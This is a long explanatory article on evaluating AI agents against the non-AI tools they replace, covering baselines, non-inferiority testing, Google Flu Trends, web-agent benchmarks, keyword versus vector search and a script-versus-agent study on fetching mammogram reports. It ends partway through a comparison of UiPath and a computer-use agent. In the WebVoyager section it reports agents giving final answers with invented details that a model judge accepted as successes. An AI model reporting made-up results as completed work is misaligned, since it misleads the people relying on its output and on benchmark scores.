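# Measuring AI agents against the simple tools they replace

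## What it means to test an agent against the tool it replaces

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as clicks, searches or orders, to finish a task. Companies often sell agents to organisations that already have a way to do the task. Suppose an office's staff answer questions about old contracts by typing keywords into a search box, and every Monday a script copies new contracts from a supplier's website into a folder. The office can buy an agent that will do both jobs on a request in plain English, or it can keep the search box and the script. To choose between them, someone has to give the agent and the existing tools the same work and compare the results and the costs. A demonstration in which the agent finds the right contract isn't enough, because the search box may find it too, in a second and for almost nothing.

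### Agents, chatbots and incumbent tools

Agents in real use have less autonomy than the word suggests. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of the surveyed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had set the sequence of tasks in advance and left the agent to complete each one, which makes such an agent fairly close to a script.

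A chatbot is a language model that answers a person in conversation and leaves any action to that person. A fair test of a chatbot must include people because the outcome depends on what they do with the answer.

The incumbent tool is the non-AI method people already use for the task, such as keyword search, a script, a calculator or a lookup table. It is often hard to isolate. Pan and colleagues found that the existing method tends to be a mix of human procedures, ageing software and document systems. In one of their cases, a human resources agent replaced a process carried out partly by people and partly by software, so there was no single program to test it against.

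A baseline is the method that researchers compare a new system's result against. An incumbent tool is one of several possible baselines.

### Four possible rivals

An employer deciding whether to move a clerk to other work should compare the agent with the clerk. Teams told Pan and colleagues that their agents take minutes to respond but are still ten times faster than people. That is a strong result for insurance paperwork that a clinic has no staff to do. The same response time would be very poor if a script could do the job in two seconds. Randomised trials also make a human comparison, in which a control group does the task without the AI system, usually with the tools its members already have. These trials do test the existing tool, but they don't separate its effect from the skill of the people using it.

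Comparing the agent with another AI system helps a buyer who has already decided to buy an AI system, or a researcher who wants to know whether a new design is an improvement. The other system may be a simpler AI baseline, which still uses a language model but might, for example, ask it one question instead of running a long chain of searches and checks. If the baseline does as well as the agent, the agent's extra complexity was unnecessary. Such a simple system is easy to confuse with an incumbent tool, but the office doesn't already own it, pays model fees to use it, and has to check it for the same invented facts, so beating it is not evidence that the agent beats keyword search.

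Running a policy that does nothing or acts at random is a way to check the test itself. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that took no action passed a fair share of the tasks, so any agent could get part of its score there without doing anything.

Only a comparison with the existing tool bears directly on whether an office should switch to an agent, because the office would otherwise keep using that tool. An agent can outperform a clerk, last year's agent and doing nothing, and still be a poor purchase. People disagree about whether the existing tool is always a fair baseline.

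### What has to be compared

The first thing to compare is the quality of the result, and most published tests measure little else. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding when a business can deploy an agent, criticizes benchmarks for mostly measuring whether an agent can complete the work. The framework also considers the reliability the buyer requires, the human oversight needed to reach it, and the operating cost. Two systems that score almost the same when working alone can need very different amounts of supervision.

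Two tools with the same success rate can fail in different ways. A search box that misses a contract shows an empty list, and the person looking at it knows to try again. If an agent picks the wrong contract and summarises it fluently, the error may go straight into a letter. Scripts can fail silently too, for instance when a supplier renames a column. So testers need to look at how bad each error is and how likely somebody is to notice it, as well as how many errors there are. Some agent benchmarks have begun to do this. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of how researchers measure agents' costs and usefulness, describes one in wireless engineering that separates small numerical deviations from violations of critical limits.

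A script given the same input normally produces the same output, while an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The survey distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With p at 0.9 and eight attempts, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance of eight in a row is only 43%. The 43% is the relevant figure for a weekly job, because every run needs to succeed. Consistency alone does not make an agent ready to deploy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as a necessary condition for deployment and warns that an agent can consistently pursue something its user did not intend.

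A tool's cost consists of setup cost, which the buyer pays once before the first task, and run cost, which covers the computing, fees and time for each task. Scripts tend to be expensive to set up and nearly free to run, and agents tend to be the other way round. In an invented example, a script costs $2,000 to write and 1 cent per task, while an agent costs $200 to configure and 41 cents per task. The script's extra $1,800 in setup, divided by the 40 cents it saves per task, gives a break-even point of 4,500 tasks, below which the agent is cheaper. Failures shift that point. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* reports that, on one benchmark, a failed or timed-out run can cost as much as a successful one. If the agent succeeds four times in five and the office reruns the failures, each finished task costs about 51 cents and the break-even point drops to roughly 3,600 tasks.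 These figures exclude the wages of whoever spots the failures, which could easily exceed all the other costs.

The last issue is the range of tasks. The script handles one website, while the agent may handle ten, including some that nobody has written a script for. Testing only the tasks the script can do favors the script, but counting every unscripted task as a failure for the script favors the agent. It seems best to report both results.

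### Superiority, non-inferiority and "no significant difference"

Suppose the office gives the script a random batch of 50 retrieval jobs and gives the agent another 50. The script completes 40 (80%) and the agent 38 (76%). A standard test finds no significant difference, but 50 jobs each are too few to tell a near-tie from a serious loss. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from the agent being 20 percentage points worse to its being 12 points better. A salesperson might still say that the agent matched the script, a kind of mistake medical statisticians have complained about for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) thought the misreading of non-significant results a far greater problem than the overrating of significant ones.

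Medicine also has terms for what counts as doing better, which *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains. In a superiority trial, researchers claim a win for the new treatment only if the whole confidence interval for its advantage over the old one lies above zero. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new treatment is not unacceptably worse. They set a margin, the largest loss they would accept in return for other benefits, such as lower cost or more convenience, and claim success if the interval excludes losses of that size or larger.

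Suppose the office would accept a success rate up to ten percentage points lower to avoid maintaining scripts. The small study cannot show that the agent is non-inferior, since a loss of 20 points is still possible. If each tool did 2,000 jobs with the same success rates as before, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 6.6 points worse. The agent would then be non-inferior, because the whole interval is below a ten-point loss, and also inferior, because the whole interval is above zero loss. Schumi and Wittes list this odd combination among the five possible outcomes of such a trial. The two findings are compatible because the agent is worse by an amount the office had said it would accept.

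The result an agent needs depends on what else it offers. If it only does the script's job, at a higher price, it has to be superior. If it also covers nine other websites, non-inferiority may be enough.

The method is easy to abuse. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of trials in online healthcare, says researchers must set the margin before the study starts, because choosing it afterwards can produce nearly any result, and must never relabel a failed superiority trial as a non-inferiority one. Careless testing also favors the newcomer. If half of the script's jobs went to the agent by mistake, the two would look more alike. The old treatment must also be given at its proper dose, so that it gets what Schumi and Wittes call a "fair fight". The equivalent of underdosing in computing is using a weak baseline, a rival that is outdated, badly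 tuned or given less time than it would get in practice.

Even when a test soundly shows that the agent and the old method tie, the result can mislead if the old method was never much good. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022) point out in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* that most such trials have no untreated group, which makes it hard to tell how a somewhat weaker new treatment compares with no treatment. Running the do-nothing policy alongside the agent and the old method would supply that comparison.

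### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case in which people overlooked the existing tool is Google Flu Trends, which predates language-model agents. It only produced a number each week, so comparing it with the existing tool is unusually straightforward.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collect reports from doctors and publish the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive a week or two late. In 2008 a team from Google and the CDC tried to estimate the current week's figure from web searches. They chose the 45 search terms, out of 50 million, whose popularity best tracked the official figures from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 and 2008 that the team had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, recounts that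 the press loved the project.

Within weeks of the paper's appearance in *Nature*, *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009) pointed out that nobody seemed to have asked how well conventional methods did. Its example was the week of March 15 to 21. The search logs for that week were complete on March 22, and by then or a few days later the CDC had published its figures for the two previous weeks. A simple projection from those two figures predicted the flu level for March 15 to 21 slightly better than that week's searches did. Flu levels usually change gradually, so the last official figures were already a good guide to the current level.

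The warning had little effect until the system went visibly wrong. In early 2013 *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), then compared Google's record with a projection from older CDC reports and found that the projection had the smaller average error. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, attributes the errors partly to changes to Google's search engine and partly to the engineers' decision to leave past CDC reports, the existing system's own output, out of the model.

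*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) later compared Google's model with an even simpler rival, a rule predicting that this week's percentage would equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's model. The rule also adapted faster. Google's model had been trained on years in which flu came in winter and failed to detect the 2009 swine flu outbreak, while last week's number rose along with the epidemic.

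Google's correlation of 0.97 hid two problems. First, correlation ignores constant bias, so a system that guesses too high nearly every week can still correlate well. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give the example of predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Second, much of Google's accuracy came from the slow movement of flu itself, which anyone could have exploited by repeating a recent figure. Only a comparison with another forecasting method could reveal this second problem, and the verdict depends on which method is chosen. When the same researchers reran the test with the CDC's figures as first released, Google missed by 0.42 points, which looks superb beside the 1.94 points for always predicting zero but makes Google look redundant beside the 0.27 points for reusing last week's number.

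That rerun answers an objection from Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. Earlier comparisons had given the old method the CDC's final figures, which include late reports that nobody had at the time. Kandula and Shaman used the figures as first released and found a narrower gap. For estimates one week ahead, excluding the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error was 0.301 for a standard forecast from the official counts and 0.382 for Google. Google was ahead in 2014–15, its last season. But the excluded season matters a lot to anyone who would have relied on Google alone, because its error that year was 5.753, against 0.431 for the forecast from official counts.

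Kandula and Shaman's stronger point is that the developers of Google Flu Trends proposed it as a supplement to official surveillance. When Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's estimates with the previous weeks' official counts, the error fell by 44%, to 0.215, lower than with either source alone. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar benefit from adding Google's data to past flu counts, which cut the average error by between 16.0% and 52.7%, depending on how much history the model learned from. Google did not announce until October 2014, after revisions in 2009 and 2013, that its new US model would take official CDC data into account as the season progressed, and it closed the service in 2015. Among agents, the equivalent of combining the two sources is a hybrid system, in which a language model and the existing tool share the work.

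## Finding information: agents against plain search

When someone in the office types "asbestos termination" into the search box, the software finds the contracts that contain those words and lists the most promising ones first, without trying to interpret what the person wants. An agent could rephrase the query, open the contracts and read them, but it would be slower and cost more. Whether an agent is worth the extra time and money depends on how often the simple list is enough.

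### How keyword search ranks documents

Many search engines order their results with BM25, a formula from the 1990s that adds up a score for each word of the query:

score = sum over the query words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length in the collection. The constants k and b are adjustable and are commonly set to 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

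Suppose the office has 1,000 contracts with an average length of 5,000 words. "Termination" appears in 900 of them and "asbestos" in 10, which gives IDFs of 0.11 and 4.56. Contract A has the average length and contains "termination" 20 times but not "asbestos". Contract B is twice as long and contains "termination" once and "asbestos" twice. A scores 0.22 and B scores 4.97, so B ranks first even though A has far more matching words.

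Repetition added little to A's score. In a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its IDF by 1, and 20 occurrences multiply it by 2.08. The multiplier cannot exceed 2.2. B's length lowered its score, because a long document is more likely to contain any given word by chance. At the average length, B would have scored 6.37.

The formula can miss a relevant document that uses different words from the search. A third contract that mentions only "hazardous fibres" scores zero for "asbestos", even if it is the one the person needs. Someone has to think of the other phrase and search again, which a language model can do.

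### A two-step search agent on web tasks

Besides finding documents, web agents operate websites by clicking, typing and scrolling. For some time, their developers mostly reported results on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 sites such as Amazon and Google Flights. By early 2025, they had reported success rates of around 90% for the leading agents.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, noticed that many WebVoyager tasks needed hardly any navigation. To measure this, they built a deliberately simple search agent. It writes one Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It can't do anything else on the site, such as fill in a form. They ran it on 100 tasks, sampled at random within each website, and judged by hand that it had solved 51%. With only 100 tasks, the rate for the whole benchmark could plausibly be anywhere from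 41% to 61%, but even 41% would be high for such a limited agent.

A score of 90% on WebVoyager is therefore less impressive than it looks. If an agent with that score solved everything the search agent solved, it solved about 39 of the other 49 tasks, or 80% of those that needed more than a query and a click. The scoring probably also inflated the results. WebVoyager's automatic judge is a language model that relies partly on the agent's final answer, and Xue and colleagues found that it often passed failed attempts because those answers contained invented details.

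However, a language model writes the search agent's query, so in the terms used earlier the agent is a simpler AI baseline, not an incumbent tool. The incumbent would be a person typing into Google, which the researchers did not test. A person would probably do at least as well as the search agent, since most people can write a query and are willing to open a second result, but they would have to spend their own time searching.

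The same researchers then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They graded each task by the number of steps a person needed: up to five was easy, six to ten medium, and eleven or more hard. On a sample of 100 tasks, split about evenly between the three grades, the search agent solved 22%. It solved nearly 50% of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Reweighting these results to match the full benchmark, which has a larger share of medium tasks, gives about 23%.

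Operator, an agent from OpenAI, solved 61% of all 300 tasks according to human judges, the best result of the six agents in the study. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 56%, and the other four solved between 28% and 31%. These scores are not directly comparable with the search agent's 22%. The researchers started the six agents on the right website for each task and told them not to use Google Search, to isolate their navigation skills, while the search agent used only Google. An agent allowed to both search Google and navigate websites might have done better.

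The four weaker agents beat the search agent by only six to nine percentage points, a gap that chance could produce with a sample of 100. They had this small lead even though they could click, type and scroll through a site, while the search agent ran one query and opened one page.

The stronger agents' relative lead over the search agent grows as the tasks get harder. In Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web*, a table of published scores, Claude Computer Use 3.7 solves 90% of the easy tasks, 49% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones. Its success rate is nearly twice the search agent's on easy tasks and more than ten times as high on hard ones.

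Many of the harder tasks require setting filters on a website, for instance to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Google cannot set those filters. Xue and colleagues attribute part of Operator's lead to its use of filters and structured search, whereas the weaker agents typed broad keyword queries into the site and missed requirements. Operator was still unreliable at filtering and sorting, which accounted for 58% of its failures. It was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks.

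### Later audits and current scores

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) went through all 643 WebVoyager tasks by hand and judged that about 15% asked for commonly known facts, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, which a language model could recall or anyone could find with a simple search. This is well below the 51% of tasks that a search agent solved, but it comes from reading the tasks rather than running an agent on them. The search agent's total also includes tasks that look as if they need navigation and turn out not to.

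The audit also found that the original instructions did not require the agent to stay on the website where it started. An agent that got stuck on a recipe site could go to a search engine and finish there, so some of the success that developers credited to navigation may have been ordinary search. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark to name the website in each task and fix other ambiguities, such as expired dates. Operator solved 68.6% of the tasks in the new version, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the old one. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. The researchers' employer, Emergence AI, makes a competing web agent, so the result calls for some caution, but it is in line with the 61% on Online-Mind2Web.

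Agents have improved a lot since then. As of August 2026, the best human-judged score on Online-Mind2Web in Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* is 97.7%, by an agent called Hark. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for a model that works from screenshots alone. On tasks that involve operating a website, agents at this level would still be far ahead of the search agent even if its 22% score were off by ten points.

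The exact size of the win is uncertain because developers use different judges. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller reports 97% for the agent sold by Müller's company, Browser Use, as scored by a judge the company built. The company built it because the usual judge looks at screenshots, and so marks a correct answer as made up when the agent got the data by running code. That is a sensible reason, but the company still scored its own agent. The same underlying model can receive very different scores. Steel.dev lists 90.5% for one agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, while Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a summary of a developer's announcement, gives 65.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 with another judge. Differences in the software around the model may explain some of that gap. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026) avoids this complication by studying how the choice of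 judging rule changes one agent's lead over another when the recorded runs stay the same.

Costs are harder to find than scores. Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists both, but it has no 2026 models. Its most successful agent, built on GPT-5, completed 42% of the 300 tasks and cost $171 to run, or 57 cents a task. The maintainers warn that a counting error has doubled some of the costs, so the true figure may be as low as 29 cents. Another agent completed 29% of the tasks for 3 cents each or less. A search is free but takes the user's time. Neither Princeton's leaderboard nor Steel.dev's table has an entry for a search-only agent, so a buyer cannot look up how much of the work a free search would have done.

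Benchmark designers have responded to the shortcuts by removing them. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, and one part of the benchmark includes only questions whose answers require interacting with a page, not just searching. This is the right choice for ranking agents, but it has a drawback for buyers, because real workloads include easy questions too. If half of an office's questions resemble the 51%, the office needs an agent for at most the other half, and a buyer can't learn this from a benchmark that leaves out the easy questions.

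### Searching for products

Online shopping allows a more direct comparison between plain keyword search and an agent that uses the same search. A search engineer tested both on two public datasets of shopping queries, one from the furniture retailer Wayfair and one from Amazon, in which people had already rated how well each product matched each query. In the first condition, the keyword search algorithm BM25 ranked the products by itself. In the second, GPT-5 received the query, could call the same BM25 search any number of times, and returned its own ranking of the ten best products.

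The measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It divides each product's relevance rating by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the best possible ordering. A perfect ranking therefore scores 1, but the score is not a percentage of correct answers. If a query has only one relevant product, the list scores 1 when that product is first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third.

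On 100 queries from each dataset, the agent raised the score from 0.56 to 0.64 for Wayfair and from 0.30 to 0.39 for Amazon. In a later run on the Amazon data, BM25 alone scored 0.29 and an agent using the cheaper GPT-5-mini scored 0.39. With a second search tool that matches by meaning, GPT-5-mini reached 0.41 and GPT-5 reached 0.45.

The agents usually called each search tool about once, took up to 20 results and put them in a better order, so most of this gain did not come from persistent searching. In one exception, a search for "pvc coupler" returned mostly network cable connectors. The agent recognised that the shopper probably wanted plumbing parts and tried "PVC pipe coupler" instead. When the engineer required at least four searches and rejected near-repeats, GPT-5-mini's score rose only from 0.41 to 0.43. A single language model call to reorder the first 20 results might therefore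 capture much of the benefit. This would be another simpler AI baseline, but the engineer did not test it.

The comparison also somewhat favored the agent. In the first test, its instructions included examples of how people had rated products, while BM25 had no equivalent beyond a double weight for words in the title. BM25 alone is also a weak baseline here, because the commercial search systems a large shop would be replacing usually interpret the query first and reorder the results afterwards. The scores do not reflect waiting time, which shoppers used to instant results would notice.

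On MS MARCO, a collection of short passages that answer people's questions, the agent did no better than a conventional search model. According to the engineer, a language model can tell a pipe fitting from a network connector because it knows what both are, but it cannot pick out the right answer to a question when it does not know the answer. The search model also had an advantage that it would not have on an office's contracts, because it had seen MS MARCO during its training. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require a test on unfamiliar documents.

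### Keyword and vector search inside an agent

The search model on MS MARCO used vector search, the usual remedy for the "hazardous fibres" problem. An embedding model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, converts every passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software converts the query the same way and returns the passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's vector, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

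Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Say the query "asbestos" becomes (0.9, 0.1), a clause on hazardous fibres becomes (0.8, 0.2) and a clause on holiday pay becomes (0.1, 0.9). The cosine similarity to the query is 0.99 for the fibres clause and 0.22 for the holiday pay clause, so the search ranks the fibres clause first even though it doesn't contain the word "asbestos". But the office has to convert every contract to vectors in advance, and again after each change. Vector search can also return passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer.

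Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from the results of a vector search. Two studies from 2026 examine whether an agent with old-fashioned keyword tools can do the same job. Both compare only tools that a language model operates, with no person using a search box, so they cannot show whether the agent was necessary.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026), in *Keyword search is all you need*, gave Claude 3 Sonnet command-line programs that find words and patterns in PDF files, and let it search repeatedly until it had an answer. In the comparison system, a single vector search fetched up to five passages, and the same model answered from them. On five sets of documents, the keyword agent averaged 95% of the vector system's score for keeping to its sources, 88% for finding the relevant passages and 91% for correct answers. It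 did worst at finding passages in a technical paper about Llama 2, where it reached 71%.

On these five sets, the keyword agent did slightly worse than the vector system, despite the paper's title. The agent did better on FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings, with a correctness score of 32.7% against 24.2%, though the paper's text gives the agent's average as 30.4%. Both scores are too low to rely on, and Claude 3 Sonnet is now a very old model. The agent could also search many times and the vector system only once, so the agent's better score on FinanceBench may be due to the extra searches rather than keyword search.

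In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem by letting the agent search repeatedly in both conditions. They modelled their keyword tool on grep, a long-established command that finds text matching a pattern. They tested ten pairings of a language model with a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to its tools, on 116 questions about long chat histories. When the search results went directly into the conversation, grep beat vector search in all ten pairings. The largest margin was 86.2% to 62.9%, and the smallest was 76.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two questions.

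When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, vector search did better in five of the ten pairings. With grep, the pairing of GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% on the same chat histories. How an agent receives search results can evidently matter more than the kind of search used.

A second experiment in the same paper casts doubt on grep's clean sweep. It repeated the test with varying amounts of irrelevant chat, and its last condition, with the full history, was nominally the same as in the first experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness now scored 94.0% with grep, up from 76.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's harness had scored higher with grep in the first experiment (81.9% to 75.0%) but now scored higher with vector search (89.7% to 78.5%). Separately, the researchers' own harness seems to have started every run with 15 results from vector search,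 including the runs meant to use grep alone.

The questions probably suited grep, because many of the answers are exact dates, numbers or preferences that appear word for word in the chat. Sen and colleagues say this and do not claim that grep is better in general. The two studies suggest that a company with a capable agent should try keyword tools before paying for a vector database.

### Choosing between the search box and the agent

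Even the cheapest search tool costs more to use inside an agent, because the model has to read what the tool returns. In one test from *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for searching long records, an agent with grep outperformed embedding models, but it used a much larger language model. The agent used about 80,000 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, for a simple question and 209,000 for one that combined several pieces of information. At that model's prices, this came to 0.02 and 0.04 yuan, both less than one US cent. With an expensive model, the same number of tokens could cost many times more.

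Some agents now also search their own records. The agent in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) summarises its earlier work to save space, but keeps the complete log and runs grep on it when it needs a detail. On one benchmark, this method used 5% fewer tokens than a rival memory method and gave more accurate answers. On another, the agent ran grep about 19 times per task and used 2.3 times as many tokens for a small gain. In a similar change, Browser Use's agent began to write short Python programs to extract data from web pages, where before it could only use tools such as clicking and typing. According to Müller, this brought the agent's biggest improvement.

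Plain search is enough for the office when a distinctive word like "asbestos" leads to a page with the answer and the person searching would recognise that answer. Someone looking up symptoms is less certain to recognise it. An agent is worth its fee when the task involves setting filters or combining several pages, or when nobody knows which words the document uses. If the filters are the same every week, a script can set them too. The office can also try the search box first and pass only the failures to the agent. On tasks like WebVoyager's, that would cut the agent's work by about half, provided someone notices when a search has failed.

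## Fetching medical reports: a browser agent against a script

The office's Monday script, which copies new contracts from a supplier's website into a folder, is a small example of robotic process automation (RPA). RPA software operates other programs through their ordinary screens, clicking and typing as a clerk would, and follows rules that a person wrote in advance. Companies often use it where two systems don't connect and somebody would otherwise have to copy information by hand. Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *ProAgent*, complained that people still have to design every workflow and that the workflows cannot handle steps that need judgement. They proposed using language models to design the workflows and handle those steps, an approach they called agentic process automation.

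### How a script and an agent do the same job

Suppose a clinic needs a patient's mammogram report from a laboratory's website. A script can fetch it in seconds. It opens the login page, fills in the password and clicks the login button. It then types the patient's name into the search field, keeps the results with "mammography" in the title and a date in the right range, opens each one and saves the file. Every step relies on a locator, an expression that identifies part of the page, such as "the button with the ID login" or "the third link in the second table".

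An agent starts from an instruction in plain English. Its software sends the content of the current page to a language model, which returns an action, such as clicking a particular button. The browser performs the action, and the software sends the model the new page. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished. Every click therefore needs at least one call to the model, which takes time and costs money.

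The agent should have an advantage when the laboratory changes its website. If the login button's ID becomes "sign-in", the page looks the same but the script can't find the button and stops. An agent can still look for whatever seems to be the login button. If the third link in the table now leads to a different document, the script may save the wrong file without any error. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which summarises research on automated website tests, attributes most breakages to changed locators and rearranged pages, not to missing functions, so an agent usually has something to find.

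### The breast clinic study

For *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues built a script and an agent for a breast specialist in Brazil who had been downloading patients' reports by hand. The job was to download from one laboratory portal all 71 mammogram and breast ultrasound reports for 69 patients from 2024 and 2025. Each tool did the job twice, a week apart. It read the patients' names from a spreadsheet, logged in once, searched for each name, chose the right exams, downloaded the reports and recorded what it had done.

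The portal had no download button. The titles in its list of exams followed no standard, and letters prepared before operations had names much like those of the reports, so both tools had to open documents and check the text. The script used Playwright, a library for controlling a browser, and had four ways of getting a PDF, which it tried in order. The agent used browser-use, an open-source library, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model.

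For each exam on the portal, a tool could download the document or leave it alone. That came to 456 decisions per tool over the two rounds.

| Two rounds combined | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted reports downloaded | 142 | 137 |
| Wanted reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Unwanted or duplicate documents left alone | 309 | 303 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
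| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script did better than the agent on every measure. It made the right decision 98.9% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the agent, and was about 13 times faster and six times cheaper. For 69 patients, the script needed about 18 minutes and the agent about four hours. Nobody has to wait while either one runs, so the delay matters less than it would in a search box. The difference in cost is also small, about $11 for a round of 71 reports.

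The accuracy gap is less certain than the gaps in speed and cost. Schulz and colleagues report how much each percentage changed between rounds, which implies that the agent made 12 errors in the first round and four in the second, while the script made three in one round and two in the other. The agent was therefore nearly as accurate as the script in the second round, a week later, and the researchers do not know why. All five missed reports were the agent's, and all came from the first round. If both tools were equally likely to miss a report, five misses would all fall on the same tool about one time in 16. That calculation assumes the misses were independent, but the portal sometimes loaded lists slowly, so one slow period could have caused several.

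Schulz and colleagues traced the script's wrong downloads to a bug that sometimes made it read the wrong embedded part of a page or start reading before loading had finished. They corrected the code and did not see the fault again. They suggest that the agent's errors may have occurred because the model misjudged the content of some reports. But in their design ordinary code checked the content, so the model may instead have made mistakes in choosing which exams to open.

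Schulz and colleagues report a "complete download rate" of 100% for both tools, meaning each collected every expected report for all 65 patients registered with the laboratory. (The other four had no records there.) This is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The agent missed five reports in the first round, so between one and five patients had incomplete files, and the rate for that round must have been between 92% and 98.5%. The 100% would make sense if the study counted a patient as complete once the reports had arrived in either round, but a clinic that ran the agent only once would still have lacked one report in 14. The researchers rely partly on the 100% figure to conclude that the two tools were equally reliable at completing the workflow, which seems too generous to the agent. A missed report is also worse than an extra one, because staff can find and delete a duplicate,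 but nothing in the folder shows that a mammogram result is missing.

In other ways the test put the agent at a disadvantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, and a stronger one might have made fewer errors, though it would probably have cost more. The extra cost is difficult to estimate because the researchers did not separate the model's fees from the cost of the cloud computer it ran on.

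The agent also had a lot of help. It shared the script's filters for dates and keywords, and its instructions were to leave capturing each PDF to ordinary code. This hybrid design is sensible, but the results don't show how an agent would do with only a request in plain English. They also don't show that an agent takes little work to set up, since programmers still had to write the filters and the download code.

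The biggest limitation is that the portal's layout never changed, so neither tool had to cope with a redesign, even though the paper's title mentions maintenance. A stable layout suits scripts best, and Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly assess whether the agent was more adaptable.

### When the script pays for itself

A buyer can redo the earlier break-even calculation with the study's run costs. The other figures are still invented, including the same setup costs of $2,000 for the script and $200 for the agent. The script costs 15.7 cents less per report, so it recovers its extra $1,800 in setup costs after about 11,500 reports. A clinic fetching 71 reports a month would take more than 13 years to reach that number, so it should probably buy the agent if only cost matters. A company fetching reports for 100 such clinics would reach it in about seven weeks.

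Suppose that the laboratory redesigns its portal from time to time and that each redesign requires a $500 repair to the script. At 20,000 reports, the agent has cost $3,940 and the script $2,600 without repairs. One redesign raises the script's total to $3,100, a second to $3,600, and a third to $4,100, which is more than the agent's. The script takes about 3,200 reports to save the $500 that a repair costs, so over the long run it stays cheaper only if the portal changes less often than once every 3,200 reports.

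This assumes that the agent keeps working after every redesign at no cost, which is optimistic because a redesign could also break the download code of an agent like the one in the study. It also ignores the cost of errors, and the agent made 11 more than the script over 142 reports. If staff spend $2 worth of time on each, the extra errors add about 15 cents to the agent's cost per report, and the script breaks even at roughly 5,800 reports instead of 11,500. This estimate doesn't account for errors such as a missed cancer finding, which nobody could price in this way.

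### What happens when the page does change

The calculation depends on how often website changes break scripts, and there isn't much data on that. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) used scripts to read the answers to 320 questions from live websites, and about 5% of the scripts needed repair during the formal evaluation because a site had changed. Those sites were public and the scripts only read them, so the repair rate could be quite different for an old laboratory portal with a login.

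*Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) is the study that comes closest to testing adaptability directly. It compares UiPath, a widely used RPA product, with Anthropic's Computer Use agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, on three practice tasks. The tasks were to copy employees' details from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields moved after every round, to watch a fictional share price until it fell below $70, and to copy details from four invoices into a file.

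On the form with moving fields, the UiPath script succeeded in all ten runs, averaging 140 seconds. The agent got a single run and did not finish it. It showed the adaptability its supporters claim for it, finding the right fields each time they moved, but after several actions the application froze, and restarting it erased the agent's memory of the task. The script's success matters more for the general argument, because it shows that a change of layout breaks a script only if the developer failed to allow for it. This developer knew in advance that the fields would move and could prepare for it, presumably by locating each field by its label instead of its position.

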